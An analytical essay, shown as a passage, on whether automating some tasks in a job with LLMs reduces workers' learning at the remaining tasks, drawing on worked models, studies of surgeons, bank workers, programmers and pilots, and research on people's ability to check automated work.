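of a day. The LLM saves half the day at $p = 1$, a third at $p = 0.75$ and nothing at $p = 0.5$. The exposure score is one half in all three cases. What makes the argument attractive is that a single number explains why the two tasks share a job and also predicts how much the LLM will save.

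Below $p = 0.5$, a programmer who let the LLM write everything would lose time. But nobody has to choose between all and nothing, and in Trammell's account workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, because the practice makes them better at the tasks it can't. A small extension of the example shows how much they might keep. Suppose the programmer writes a share $c$ of the code by hand, and debugging speed rises in a straight line from $p$, when the LLM writes everything, to full speed, when the programmer does. The work then takes

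$$0.5c + \frac{0.5}{p + (1-p)c}$$

of a day. With $p = 0.5$ this is shortest at $c \approx 0.41$, where it comes to 0.91. The programmer types two-fifths of the code by hand, though the LLM would write it for nothing, and saves 9% of the day. With $p = 0.25$ the best choice is to type 82% of the code, and the saving is about 1%. Once $p$ is above roughly 0.62, it pays to hand over all the coding.

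In Trammell's account, this programmer's typing is efficient, even if it looks like stubbornness. Bick and colleagues found low use of AI in many exposed occupations, which fits this account but also fits more ordinary explanations, such as bad tools or workers who have never tried them.

If the LLM later learns to debug as well, the programmer has no reason left to practice coding. The saving rises from 9% to 100%, even though the new tool can do only one more task than the old one. Trammell calls a cluster of tasks with strong spillovers among them a workflow, and claims that finishing the automation of a workflow adds more output than starting it.

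### A job with five tasks

The gains build up more gradually when a job has more tasks. Suppose a job has five equal tasks, and each task the worker gives up cuts productivity at every remaining task by ten percentage points. After the worker gives up $k$ tasks, the remaining work takes $0.2(5-k)/(1-0.1k)$ of the time the whole job originally took.

| Tasks automated | Productivity at the remaining tasks | Time saved | Time saved in a simple sum | Output per hour | Output per hour in a simple sum |
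|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 11% | 20% | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 80% | 25% | 40% | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 70% | 43% | 60% | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 60% | 67% | 80% | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 5 | none remain | 100% | 100% | no labor needed | no labor needed |

Automating the first task saves 11% of the time, and automating the fifth saves 33%. The simple sum overstates the saving at every stage before the last, by as much as 17 percentage points when three tasks are automated.

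The last two columns are easy to misread. Output per hour accelerates even in the simple sum, because each automated task removes the same amount of time from a smaller total. So accelerating gains alone don't show that a firm has a learning spillover. The firm would have to find that its workers had become slower at the tasks they kept.

Ten points is an arbitrary choice, and the result is sensitive to it. At two points, the savings are 18% after one task and 78% after four, nearly the simple sum. At twenty points, the remaining work takes a full day whether the tool does one, two, three or four tasks, so the tool saves nothing until it can do all five. This is the "no effect" end of Trammell's claim. Past twenty points, workers would refuse the tool until it could do everything. The strength of the argument therefore depends on the size of the spillover, which exposure studies don't measure.

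Assuming equal spillovers also hides the effect of the order in which tasks are automated. Suppose instead that drafting is the only task workers learn from, and that giving it up cuts productivity at the other four by 40 points. A firm that automates drafting first needs $0.8/0.6 = 1.33$ days to do what used to take one. A firm that leaves drafting until last saves the same as in the simple sum: 20%, 40%, 60% and then 80% as it automates the other four. LLMs became useful for drafting and coding early. If those are the tasks that teach the most, early tools would disappoint for a reason that may not apply to later ones.

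The time saved also depends on how the tasks AI can do are spread across jobs. Suppose ten people each have the five-task job in the table, and an AI system can do 20 of their 50 tasks. If it can do two tasks in every job, it saves 25% of the time. If it can do every task in four of the jobs and none in the other six, it saves 40%. The average exposure score is 0.4 in both cases.

### Other reasons for jobs with several tasks

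Inferring spillovers from job design is the easiest step to challenge, because firms have other reasons to keep tasks together. In Demirer and colleagues' model, the firm weighs the lower wages of narrow jobs against the cost of coordinating more of them. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* includes the reconstruction cost of splitting a job. Hiring a second person also takes advertising, training and a manager's time, regardless of any learning spillovers between the tasks.

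The convexity still holds under some of these rival explanations. A programmer has to reconstruct a colleague's code and may have to reconstruct an LLM's, so the $0.5/p$ arithmetic applies whether $p$ measures lost learning or a clumsy hand-off. In the bundling model, automation splits a job if the machine has standardized interfaces, and it can widen a job if running the machine requires the worker's own knowledge of the context.

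If a firm combined two tasks in one job only to avoid hiring and scheduling a second person, however, automating one of them saves the worker all the time it took. Something close to this happens at supermarket checkouts. The field experiment in *Automation Enables Specialization* rotated cashiers between the usual job, scanning and collecting payment, and a job in which they only scanned. In the usual job, cashiers who scanned faster took longer to collect payment, as though effort at one task made effort at the other harder. When they only scanned, their scanning productivity rose by over 10%, and neither learning nor a different mix of customers explained the gain.

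Inferring a learning spillover from the fact that cashiers do both tasks would give the wrong sign. If the two tasks took equal time, the cashier's $p$ would be about 1.1 and a payment machine would save 55% of the shift, more than the 50% given by the simple sum. Scanning is routine and involves little to understand, so the result may not carry over to programming or law. But it does show that the design of a job is poor evidence for the size of $p$.

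### Workers who learn from the machine's output

Trammell's programmer types code by hand to understand it, but reading the LLM's code might work as well. If debugging goes at half speed without reading, and a tenth of a day spent reading restores full speed, the work takes 0.6 of a day. That saves 40%, compared with 9% when the programmer learns by typing. If reading closes only half the gap, so that $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the saving is still 23%.

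So the convexity depends on how much less a person learns from reading code than from writing it. Trammell welcomed an experiment by Shen and Tamkin as finding roughly the predicted effect among programmers. Even if reading teaches less per line, it is so much faster than writing that it could teach more per hour, and workers would then choose it first. This objection is weaker where the spillover is a general ability that takes years to form, since a person can read a program well enough to fix it today without becoming a programmer who could have written it.

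Slow spillovers also weaken the claim that workers will keep practicing. The programmer who types two-fifths of the code gets the benefit the same afternoon. If the benefit came slowly, the programmer would hand over all the coding and save the full half day at first, but the saving would shrink as debugging skill declined.

### Small gains without any lost learning

Human bottlenecks later in the production chain could also explain small gains from partial automation, without any learning effects. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that strong gains from AI coding tools shrank on the way to released software, and they attribute this to such bottlenecks. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, a low value,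 meaning that neither can easily stand in for the other.

To see how low, suppose output depends on AI effort $A$ and human effort $H$ with equal weights:

$$Y = \left(0.5A^{-3} + 0.5H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent of $-3$ corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. Starting from $A = H = 1$, doubling $A$ raises output by 21%, and unlimited $A$ raises it by only 26%. Human effort limits output, so more code adds little until people can review, test and release it faster.

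This account also predicts that the last pieces of automation are worth the most, because the gains come when the bottleneck is removed. The two accounts differ on what happens to the people at the bottleneck. In the weak-link account, a reviewer spends as long on each change as before but has more changes to review, while in Trammell's the reviewer spends longer on each change because someone or something else wrote it. A firm could check this by timing reviews of similar code before and after adopting the tool. Both effects could occur at once, in which case total output alone would not separate them.

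### Spillovers among machines

Machines can learn from doing tasks too, and Trammell's last step depends on this. A person can work in only a few workflows in a lifetime, but one AI system can work in hundreds. If the system learns by doing, experience from one job improves its work in others, and automating two jobs has more than twice the effect of automating one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine doing only one job produces 100 units a day, and that each further job it does adds 10 units a day to its output in every job. Two jobs give 220 units a day and ten jobs give 1,900.

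Automating one task can therefore reduce what a person learns while giving the machine more to learn from. When an LLM takes over coding, for example, the programmer loses practice, but the LLM's developer may gain a record of what worked. That record helps automate debugging, the step that brings the large gain.

*Data-Driven Automation*, by the MIT economists Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia, models the machines' side. Either people or capital can produce each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. People's productivity never changes, so the model leaves out human learning altogether. Capital's productivity at task $i$ is $f_i A_i^{\eta}$, where $f_i$ describes how well the task makes use of data, and $\eta$, which lies between 0 and 1, makes each further record less useful than the last. The data that help at task $i$ come from other tasks as well:

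$$A_i = \int W(i,j)\,D_j\,dj$$

Here $D_j$ is the stock of data from all past production of task $j$, and $W(i,j)$ is how much those data help with task $i$. For example, data on composing emails should help a model write advertising copy but not steer a car. Data accumulate as a free by-product of production and never wear out.

Spillovers can determine whether automation ever reaches nearly all tasks. Without them, the outcome depends on how easily buyers can replace one task's output with another's. If that is very easy, and tasks differ enough in how well they use data, capital concentrates in the data-rich tasks, which makes them even richer in data, and people keep some tasks permanently. But if data from every task can reach every other through a limited number of steps, perhaps from coding to mathematics to engineering design, machines eventually take over nearly all tasks, however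 easily one task's output replaces another's.

The speed is a different matter. When tasks are not close substitutes, the model implies that the share of tasks people still do falls, in the long run, in proportion to

$$t^{-\eta/(1-\eta)}$$

where $t$ is time. The simulations use $\eta = 0.2$, which makes the exponent $-1/4$. Late in the process, then, halving the human share takes fifteen times as long as everything up to that point. When the economists add spillovers and simulate the result, stronger spillovers give automation a one-time boost and leave its long-run speed alone. The diminishing returns explain much of this: doubling every $W$ multiplies capital's productivity by $2^{0.2}$, or about 1.15, once. Drawing on data from a wider range of tasks, at the same total strength, makes little difference when tasks complement each other, because their data stocks are already in balance.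 It makes a large difference when tasks are close substitutes. There, adding spillovers turns a shrinking automated share into a growing one.

Stronger spillovers can delay automation in part of the economy. In one version of the model, a data-rich core, perhaps software, feeds data mainly to itself. As the core becomes more productive, it attracts capital that would otherwise go to the rest of the economy, so people keep doing the tasks there for longer.

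These results assume fixed capital, which may be realistic when supply chains limit how fast firms can add computing power. In a version of the model where households can save and invest, output becomes unbounded in finite time, even though that version has no spillovers across tasks. The slowness therefore comes from learning from data without adding capital, and these results don't apply to an economy that is building data centers.

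Trammell's curve relates output to the number of tasks automated, and *Data-Driven Automation* relates the number of tasks automated to time. The timing of the gains also depends on how the long tail of tasks that people keep is spread across jobs, which neither model specifies. If one or two of these tasks remain in every job, most workflows stay partly manual, and the largest gains don't come until the last tasks are automated. If the tail consists of a few whole jobs, the other workflows are fully automated early, and their gains come early too.

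In *Crashing Waves vs Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O\*NET. They found broad, steady improvement rather than sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in 2025. Broad improvement suggests that many jobs will be partly automated for a while and that many workflows will then be fully automated at around the same time. Windfall Trust's newsletter item *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* concludes from Trammell's paper that automation would come later than task models predict, but faster, so governments should strengthen safety nets before people lose their jobs.

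### What tests on whole projects show

If the steep part of the curve begins when AI can finish a workflow, tests of single tasks cannot show how close AI is to that point. Second Thoughts' essay *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues from software engineering that a list of a project's tasks is useful but leaves out part of the whole. In autumn 2025, the gap between AI's results on single tasks and on whole projects was very wide. Windfall Trust reports that the best model came close to parity with professionals, at 47%, on OpenAI's GDPval, a test built from well-specified tasks in 44 occupations. The best agent managed only 2.5% on whole freelance projects.

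That second figure comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The index contains 240 real projects by freelancers on Upwork, in 23 fields that include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's files with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

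The best score then rose quickly. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6 and, by July 2026, 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. The July agents worked with a second agent that opened the files, compared them with the client's brief and sent them back for repair. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, against $50 for the other models. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

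The climb from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year resembles Trammell's curve, but a simpler mechanism could also produce it. Suppose each project had five equally hard parts, and failing any one meant failing the project. A success rate of 48% on each part would give 2.5% on projects, 69% would give 16% and 84% would give 41%. Steady progress on the parts would then produce accelerating gains on whole projects, without any role for learning. Some evidence counts against this simple explanation too. Longer projects presumably have more parts, so AI should fail at them more often, but 新智元 reports that the usual link between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI breaks down on this index.

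For the two in five projects that Fable 5.2 completes, $p$ drops out of the calculation because nobody has to finish a partly done job. The client saves nearly all the time except that spent writing the brief and checking the result.

Freelance projects are a favorable sample, though, and Trammell's reasoning suggests why. A client who buys an animation from a stranger has already separated that work from everything else the client does, and would be unlikely to do so if making animations taught its staff something they needed. Employers presumably keep work with strong spillovers in house, and that work is further from the end of the curve. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including those two, on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Someone still has to find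 what is wrong with work that falls short, and how long that takes depends on how well they know work they didn't do.

The five-task calculation also applies to freelancers, with whole projects in place of tasks. An animator who loses two of five commissions to an AI system will do the remaining three as fast as before only if working on the lost two would not have built skills that help with the rest.

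## How much practice at one task improves another

In the five-task job, automation saves almost as much as the simple sum if each lost task lowers the worker's productivity by two points, and saves nothing until the last task is automated if each lowers it by twenty. Both numbers are hypothetical, but operations researchers have measured something close to the real ones. To find out whether managers should keep people on one task or move them between several, they related how well people worked to how much they had already done of the same task and of other tasks.

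### What a related task teaches

Kc and Staats (2012), in *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts for ten years, starting soon after surgeons adopted a new way of bypassing blocked arteries. In the older operation, a machine does the work of the heart and lungs while the surgeon sews a graft onto a stopped heart. In the new one, the surgeon sews the graft onto a beating heart, which takes more dexterity. Before each of 6,516 beating-heart operations, Kc and Staats counted how many the surgeon had already done, and how many other heart operations. They then estimated how both counts affected the probability $P$ that the patient died within 30 days:

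$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = -0.00398\,F - 0.00094\,R + \text{other terms}$$

Here $F$ is the number of earlier beating-heart operations and $R$ the number of other heart operations. The other terms account for the patient's age and health, the hospital, the date and the surgeon's general ability. Each additional beating-heart operation cut the odds of death by 0.4%, while each additional heart operation of another kind cut them by 0.09%, about a quarter as much. Because each surgeon has a separate term, the estimate compares the same surgeon's results over time, so it doesn't simply reflect good surgeons attracting more patients.

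Each related operation helped about a quarter as much as a beating-heart operation, but the average surgeon had done 321 related operations and only 91 beating-heart ones. On the estimates above, the related operations cut the odds of death by 26% and the beating-heart operations cut them by 30%.

Kc and Staats call the result robust, and its direction is, but its size depends on which variables the equation includes. When the equation leaves out patients' age and health, practice on a related operation helps about a twentieth as much as practice on a beating-heart one. When it includes a measure of how varied each surgeon's operations were, the figure is about a seventh. Only about 3.5% of patients died, roughly 230 people, so the data don't allow a very precise estimate of the smaller effect of related operations.

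A surgeon's past beating-heart operations at a hospital were associated with better results there, but those done at other hospitals were associated with worse results. Kc and Staats suggest that surgeons may misapply habits from another hospital. Related operations helped wherever the surgeon had done them.

The ratio is similar in office work, but the effects are much smaller. *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks* (Staats and Gino, 2012) studied the home-loan line at Shinsei Bank in Japan, which divides each application into 17 stages, such as typing in an applicant's details or requesting a credit report. Over two and a half years, 111 workers completed nearly 600,000 of these tasks, averaging 2.7 minutes each. Each earlier task at the same stage that day made the next one 0.034% faster, while each earlier task at a different stage made it 0.012% faster, about a third as much.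 By the hundredth task of the day, someone who had stayed at one stage would be about 3.7% faster than average, and someone who had split the day evenly among four stages would be 2.3% faster than average.

### Variety over months

Over longer periods, mixed experience improved speed more than specialization did. Staats and Gino used their estimates to compare two hypothetical workers who had each done 10,000 tasks. The one who had divided them among four stages would work 23% faster than the one who had done only one stage.

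The comparison would mean little if the bank had given varied work to its best people, but managers reported that a computer system moved workers to wherever a backlog formed, regardless of talent. Staats and Gino also found no sign that some workers consistently got more variety than others.

Learning may explain only part of the 23%. Someone who types the same fields for months gets bored, and boredom slows people down whether or not they have lost any skill. Staats and Gino therefore use the term "experience curve" instead of "learning curve". They also found that people worked fastest on Saturdays, when they could go home as soon as they finished, which suggests that they could have worked faster on other days. If variety helped mainly by keeping people interested, a firm that automated three of the four stages could recover much of the lost speed by giving the worker something else to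 do.

Software maintenance involves less repetition, since each fault is a slightly different problem. Narayanan, Balasubramanian and Swaminathan (2009), in *A Matter of Balance*, analyzed 5,711 maintenance tasks by 88 people at an offshore support firm. Specialization made people more productive, but they did best with a balance of specialization and variety. The effect of variety was nonlinear, and too much could hinder learning.

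To measure the balance, Narayanan and colleagues adapted an index that economists use for market concentration. If $p_k$ is the share of an engineer's past work that was in module $k$ of the software, the index is

$$H = \sum_k p_k^2$$

Consider two engineers who have each fixed 15 bugs across five modules. The engineer who fixed three bugs in each module has $H = 0.2$, while the engineer who fixed eleven in one module and one in each of the other four has $H \approx 0.56$.

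Narayanan (2007), in *Essays on Operational Productivity and Customer Satisfaction in Offshore Software Projects*, earlier applied this index to 193 engineers and 12,503 bugs. Engineers took longer when they first worked on a module, but the delay was smaller for those with more experience. Narayanan infers that skill at fixing familiar modules carries over to unfamiliar ones. But the study measured experience as days since the engineer joined the firm, so some of the benefit could come from knowing whom to ask. Some of the harm from too much variety may also come from interruptions rather than learning, because managers said that colleagues more often asked engineers with broad experience for help, which took time from those engineers' own work.

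Variety can also help a whole team. In *How does the Division of Labor Affect Team Productivity?*, Liu (2025) studied a feature introduced by GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, that automatically spreads tasks among a team's members. Liu compared 3,864 teams that turned it on with similar teams that didn't. The adopting teams became less specialized and wrote 21% more lines of code, and the quality of their output, which Liu measured by the stars that users gave the project, rose by 4%. However, they accepted a smaller share of submitted code. Liu attributes much of the gain to knowledge moving between tasks. But the teams' communication also rose by 13%, so programmers may have learned more from one another than from their own practice at new tasks. The teams also chose to turn the feature on, and some may have done so because they were about to take on more work.

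### Near and far transfer

Psychologists have found much evidence that practicing one task helps with similar tasks (near transfer), but little that it helps with very different ones (far transfer). In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practice estimating the areas of rectangles, and found that they improved much less at estimating other sizes and shapes. They proposed that practice carries over only to the extent that two tasks share the same elements. Chess skill can be similarly narrow. William Chase and Herbert Simon reported in 1973 that, after seeing a board for a few seconds, a master could reconstruct positions from real games far better than a beginner, but lost almost all of that advantage when the pieces were placed at random.

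A worker can also have useful knowledge without noticing that it applies. In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read a story about a general, then gave them a medical puzzle with the same solution as the general's problem. Most people solved the puzzle with a hint that the story would help, and far fewer did without it. This fits Lindbeck and Snower's suggestion that workers may need a reason to apply what they learned in one task to another.

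Schilling, Vidal and colleagues (2003), in *Learning by Doing Something Else*, tested how related and unrelated practice affected teams of students playing the board game Go. Teams that alternated Go with Reversi, a similar board game, improved faster than teams that played only Go, but teams that alternated it with the card game cribbage did not. Staats and Gino caution that these students were new to the games, enjoyed them and played at their own pace for a day, unlike people who process loans for a living. Among 3,475 regular players of the online game *Destiny*, Stafford, Devlin and colleagues found that switching between modes of play had no effect on how fast they improved.

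Most of the possible spillovers between tasks in a job are probably close to zero. The contracts assistant's five tasks allow twenty spillovers, counting each direction separately, but showing visitors round the yard has almost nothing in common with searching old contracts. Drafting and checking contracts have a lot in common, since both require knowing what a clause does.

Practice at one task therefore improves another most when the two are similar, and an AI system that can do one of two similar tasks can often do the other. If it both drafts and checks contracts, nobody needs the checking skill that people used to build by drafting. The lost practice matters most when two tasks are similar enough for practice at one to help people with the other, but AI can do only one of them. For example, it may be able to handle a supplier contract but not a broken pallet in the yard.

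### Skills that people take to the next job

Gathmann and Schönberg, in *How General Is Human Capital?* (2010), measured how far skills carry between occupations in Germany by comparing the occupations' tasks. As in Freund and Mann's model, people who changed occupation tended to choose one with similar tasks, and the tasks were more similar when people had more experience. Task-specific skills accounted for up to 52% of the growth in individual wages.

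That is a large share, but most of it reflects skill at a task that recurs in the next job, so it doesn't measure how much practice at one task improves another. It does suggest that a worker who stops practicing a task earns less in later jobs that need it, a loss that an exposure score for the current job leaves out.

Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues (2025), in *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital*, inferred which skills depend on others from the skills that American occupations require together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 occupations need mathematics, 40 need programming and 36 need both. Then 90% of the programming occupations need mathematics, but only 36% of the mathematics occupations need programming, so programming probably builds on mathematics. In the real data, specialized skills often depended on broad ones in this way. The researchers also examined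 70 million job changes and concluded that careers tend to progress from general skills to the specialized skills that depend on them.

This is the best support for the idea that advanced work needs a foundation, but that foundation consists of general skills, which differ from routine tasks. People learn much of their reading and arithmetic at school. An AI system that takes over document review removes one chance to practice careful reading, and the data on required skills can't show how much that practice helped. Employers may also require mathematics as a sign of ability, even if no one uses it to learn the specialized skill.

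### Whether routine work stops teaching

Most of the gain on Wright's learning curve for aircraft comes early. If office tasks follow a similar curve, a firm could keep most of the learning from a routine task by having each newcomer do the first few hundred repetitions.

The analysis of surgeons can't test this, because its equation assumes that every operation lowers the odds of death by the same percentage. Staats and Gino allowed the effect to change as experience grew. At the bank, experience at the same stage helped most at first, but its benefit wore off faster than that of experience at other stages. Both effects eventually turned negative, for workers whose experience was nearly two standard deviations above average. Boredom is one possible cause.

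*Automation Enables Specialization* studied 38 cashiers and more than 152,000 transactions at four supermarkets in Singapore. The cashiers scanned over 10% faster when a kiosk took the payments, but they seem to have already been past the point where more practice at scanning would speed them up. They were no faster on a second scan-only day in a row than on the first, and no faster late in a shift than early in it.

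The researchers slightly favor the explanation that collecting payment had made scanning more tiring. Slower cashiers gained more when they stopped collecting payment, which fits this explanation if they had found it hardest to do both tasks. Less switching between tasks may also have contributed.

For simple tasks and experienced workers, the benefit of having less to do can easily exceed any loss of learning. But the experiment couldn't detect a slow loss, because the cashiers already knew the whole job and the daily rotation soon sent them back to a counter where they took payments.

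People may also learn from the exceptions they meet in routine work. Suppose one supplier contract in fifty contains an unusual liability clause. An assistant who reads 500 contracts sees ten unusual clauses and 490 ordinary ones. If an AI system reads them all and passes on only the ten, the assistant can study the exceptions in a morning. That may be a better lesson than weeks of reading, or a worse one, since recognizing what is unusual depends on knowing what is ordinary. None of these studies shows which is true, and how much routine work a newcomer needs depends on it.

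### How large the loss could be

At the bank and in the operating room, a unit of practice at a related task helped between a twentieth and a third as much as a unit at the same task. The total benefit depends on how much related work people do. If a surgeon had done none of the 321 related operations, their patients' odds of death would be about 35% higher on the main estimate and about 7% higher on the lowest.

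The bank's figure of 23% is the closest counterpart to the debugging speed $p$ in the coder-debugger example. The worker who had done only one stage is like someone whose other three stages have been automated, and works at about 0.8 times the speed of the worker with varied experience. At $p = 0.8$, the LLM saves the programmer about 38% of the day, compared with the 50% implied by the exposure score. Handing over all the coding is still worthwhile, since $p$ is well above the threshold of about 0.62. In the five-task job, if a worker who gives up three tasks loses a fifth of their speed, automation saves 50% of the time, compared with 60% from the simple sum.

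A spillover of this size means exposure scores overstate the time saved, but most of the saving remains. For automation to save no time until the last task in the five-task job is automated, each lost task would have to reduce productivity on the remaining tasks by 20 points, about three times what the bank's figure implies. Law or programming may come closer to that than loan processing does, because their tasks are harder to master. The surgeons' results make a substantial effect on quality plausible in skilled work, but they measure odds of death, which can't be converted into hours of work.

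The bank's figure could also overstate or understate the learning spillover. It includes the effect of boredom, which would make the spillover smaller than it looks. It also assumes the narrow worker gets four times as much practice at the one remaining stage, which offsets some of the learning lost from the other stages. A firm that automated three stages and cut the worker's hours instead of adding more work at the fourth could see a bigger drop.

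None of these studies measures what happens to a person's skill at one task when AI does the other. They mostly show that people who have done more related work perform better, and concluding that people who stop doing it get worse requires a further assumption. Only the supermarket experiment had a machine take over part of the job. The machine was a payment kiosk, which gives the cashier nothing to check, whereas a lawyer who signs off on an AI's contract summary has to notice when it is wrong.

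## Whether people can check work they no longer do

A lawyer who signs off on an AI's contract summary needs monitoring ability, the skill of noticing that another person's or a machine's work is wrong and working out why. People can do one without the other. For example, a lawyer who senses that a summary is wrong but can't find the missing clause still has to read the whole contract.

Checking work is also a task, and people may get better at it by doing the work themselves. If this learning spillover exists, a firm that automates the work also weakens the checks it relies on to catch the machine's mistakes. Engineers worried about this in chemical plants and cockpits decades before LLMs existed.

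### What automation leaves to the operator

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described plants where designers automate whatever they can. The control-room operator gets an arbitrary collection of leftover tasks, mainly watching the automatic equipment and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that operators used to maintain by running the plant. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and corrects. Without practice, the experienced operator becomes more like the novice, but has to step in when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. Diagnosis also suffers, because people recall knowledge well only if they use it often. Bainbridge argued that they build such knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching can't replace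 practice.

Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. A programmer debugging a program they didn't write is in a similar position.

Bainbridge expected some of the damage to be delayed. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, and the plant was "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have.

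Monitoring is also difficult because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Designers also install a controller because it outperforms the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether it is working well, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

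That last point limits the argument about lost practice. If a machine's decisions are too fast or complex for even a well-practiced operator to check, losing practice doesn't make the checks any worse. Lost practice matters for errors that only a skilled person would catch.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practice on simulators. She also suggested that machines should fail obviously, and that if people must check a machine's decisions in detail, it should make them in ways and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

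The paper is mostly an argument illustrated by a few studies, and some of that argument depends on time pressure. A contracts assistant puzzled by a clause can look it up or ask a colleague, while an aircraft crew may have only seconds.

### An experiment with 52 programmers

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help stops people from learning what they would need to supervise it. They recruited 52 developers who wrote Python every week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. Each developer had up to 35 minutes to write both a timer that prints every second while other functions run and code that retrieves records and handles missing ones.

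Half the developers, chosen at random, had a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write a full solution on request. Everyone could search the web. Afterwards, without AI, they all took a 14-question quiz on finding errors, reading code and explaining concepts.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, Tamkin's employer. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so these means may be slightly off. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

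The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one for people with AI, and had to solve them alone. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding the concepts that the quiz tested. The explanation is plausible, but they had not planned the breakdown by question type in advance.

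They also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
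| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

People who used the assistant in the last three ways scored about as well as those without AI, or better. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Curious programmers may ask more questions and also do better on quizzes. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that random assignment supports a causal claim about the average effect of AI, but not about the differences between ways of using it.

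Other experiments fill part of this gap by assigning how people use AI. In *Borrowed or kept?*, some people had to adopt an AI's output in a writing session, and others had to commit to their own position before consulting it. Twenty minutes later, without AI, the first group but not the second reasoned worse than people who had never used it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam.

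The programmer who types two-fifths of the code by hand to stay good at debugging may not learn much from the typing itself. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it. The learning probably comes from working out what the code should do, which people may also be able to do by questioning code they didn't write.

The experiment lasted little more than an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so we don't know whether the gap would have lasted a month or closed as the developers kept using Trio. They earned a flat fee and had no job that depended on knowing the library. The experiment also used GPT-4o, now an old model, through a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that write and run code on their own to reduce learning further, since they need less human involvement, though newer agents may also leave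 fewer errors to find.

The experiment didn't measure how fast people could debug afterwards, which is what $p$ represents in the coder-debugger example. The ratio of the quiz scores, 50 to 67, is about 0.75, which is one of the values of $p$ used in that example, but it isn't an estimate of $p$. Someone who gets half the questions wrong might find a real bug a little later than a colleague, or never find it. The result fits the direction of the effect Trammell predicted, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

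Developers who supervise coding agents report that it is hard to check code they haven't written. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% rated understanding and reviewing such code as very or extremely demanding, though 83% said that agents reduced their workload. Some developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) felt they had to review everything again each time an agent fixed something, because the fix might have changed other parts of the code. These are impressions rather than measured times, but they suggest that $p$ is below 1.

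### Pilots who no longer navigate by hand

Shen and Tamkin studied people learning something new. For experienced workers, who already have the skill, the question is how much of it they lose.

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, about three-quarters of it in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. The researchers varied the amount of automation and graded the pilots' performance.

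The 16 pilots had kept most of their manual flying skill. They controlled the aircraft reasonably well without flying aids, although only two ever practiced with all the aids switched off. Their navigation was much worse without the computer. Seven were off by at least two nautical miles in judging where they had to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

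The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the system that warns of failures. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong. But when the heading indicator failed, only ten of the 16 compared it with the other instruments, and only nine worked out the problem. When the altimeter lagged, 13 diagnosed the fault, but 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. The pilots were better at noticing an error than at explaining it or avoiding its consequences.

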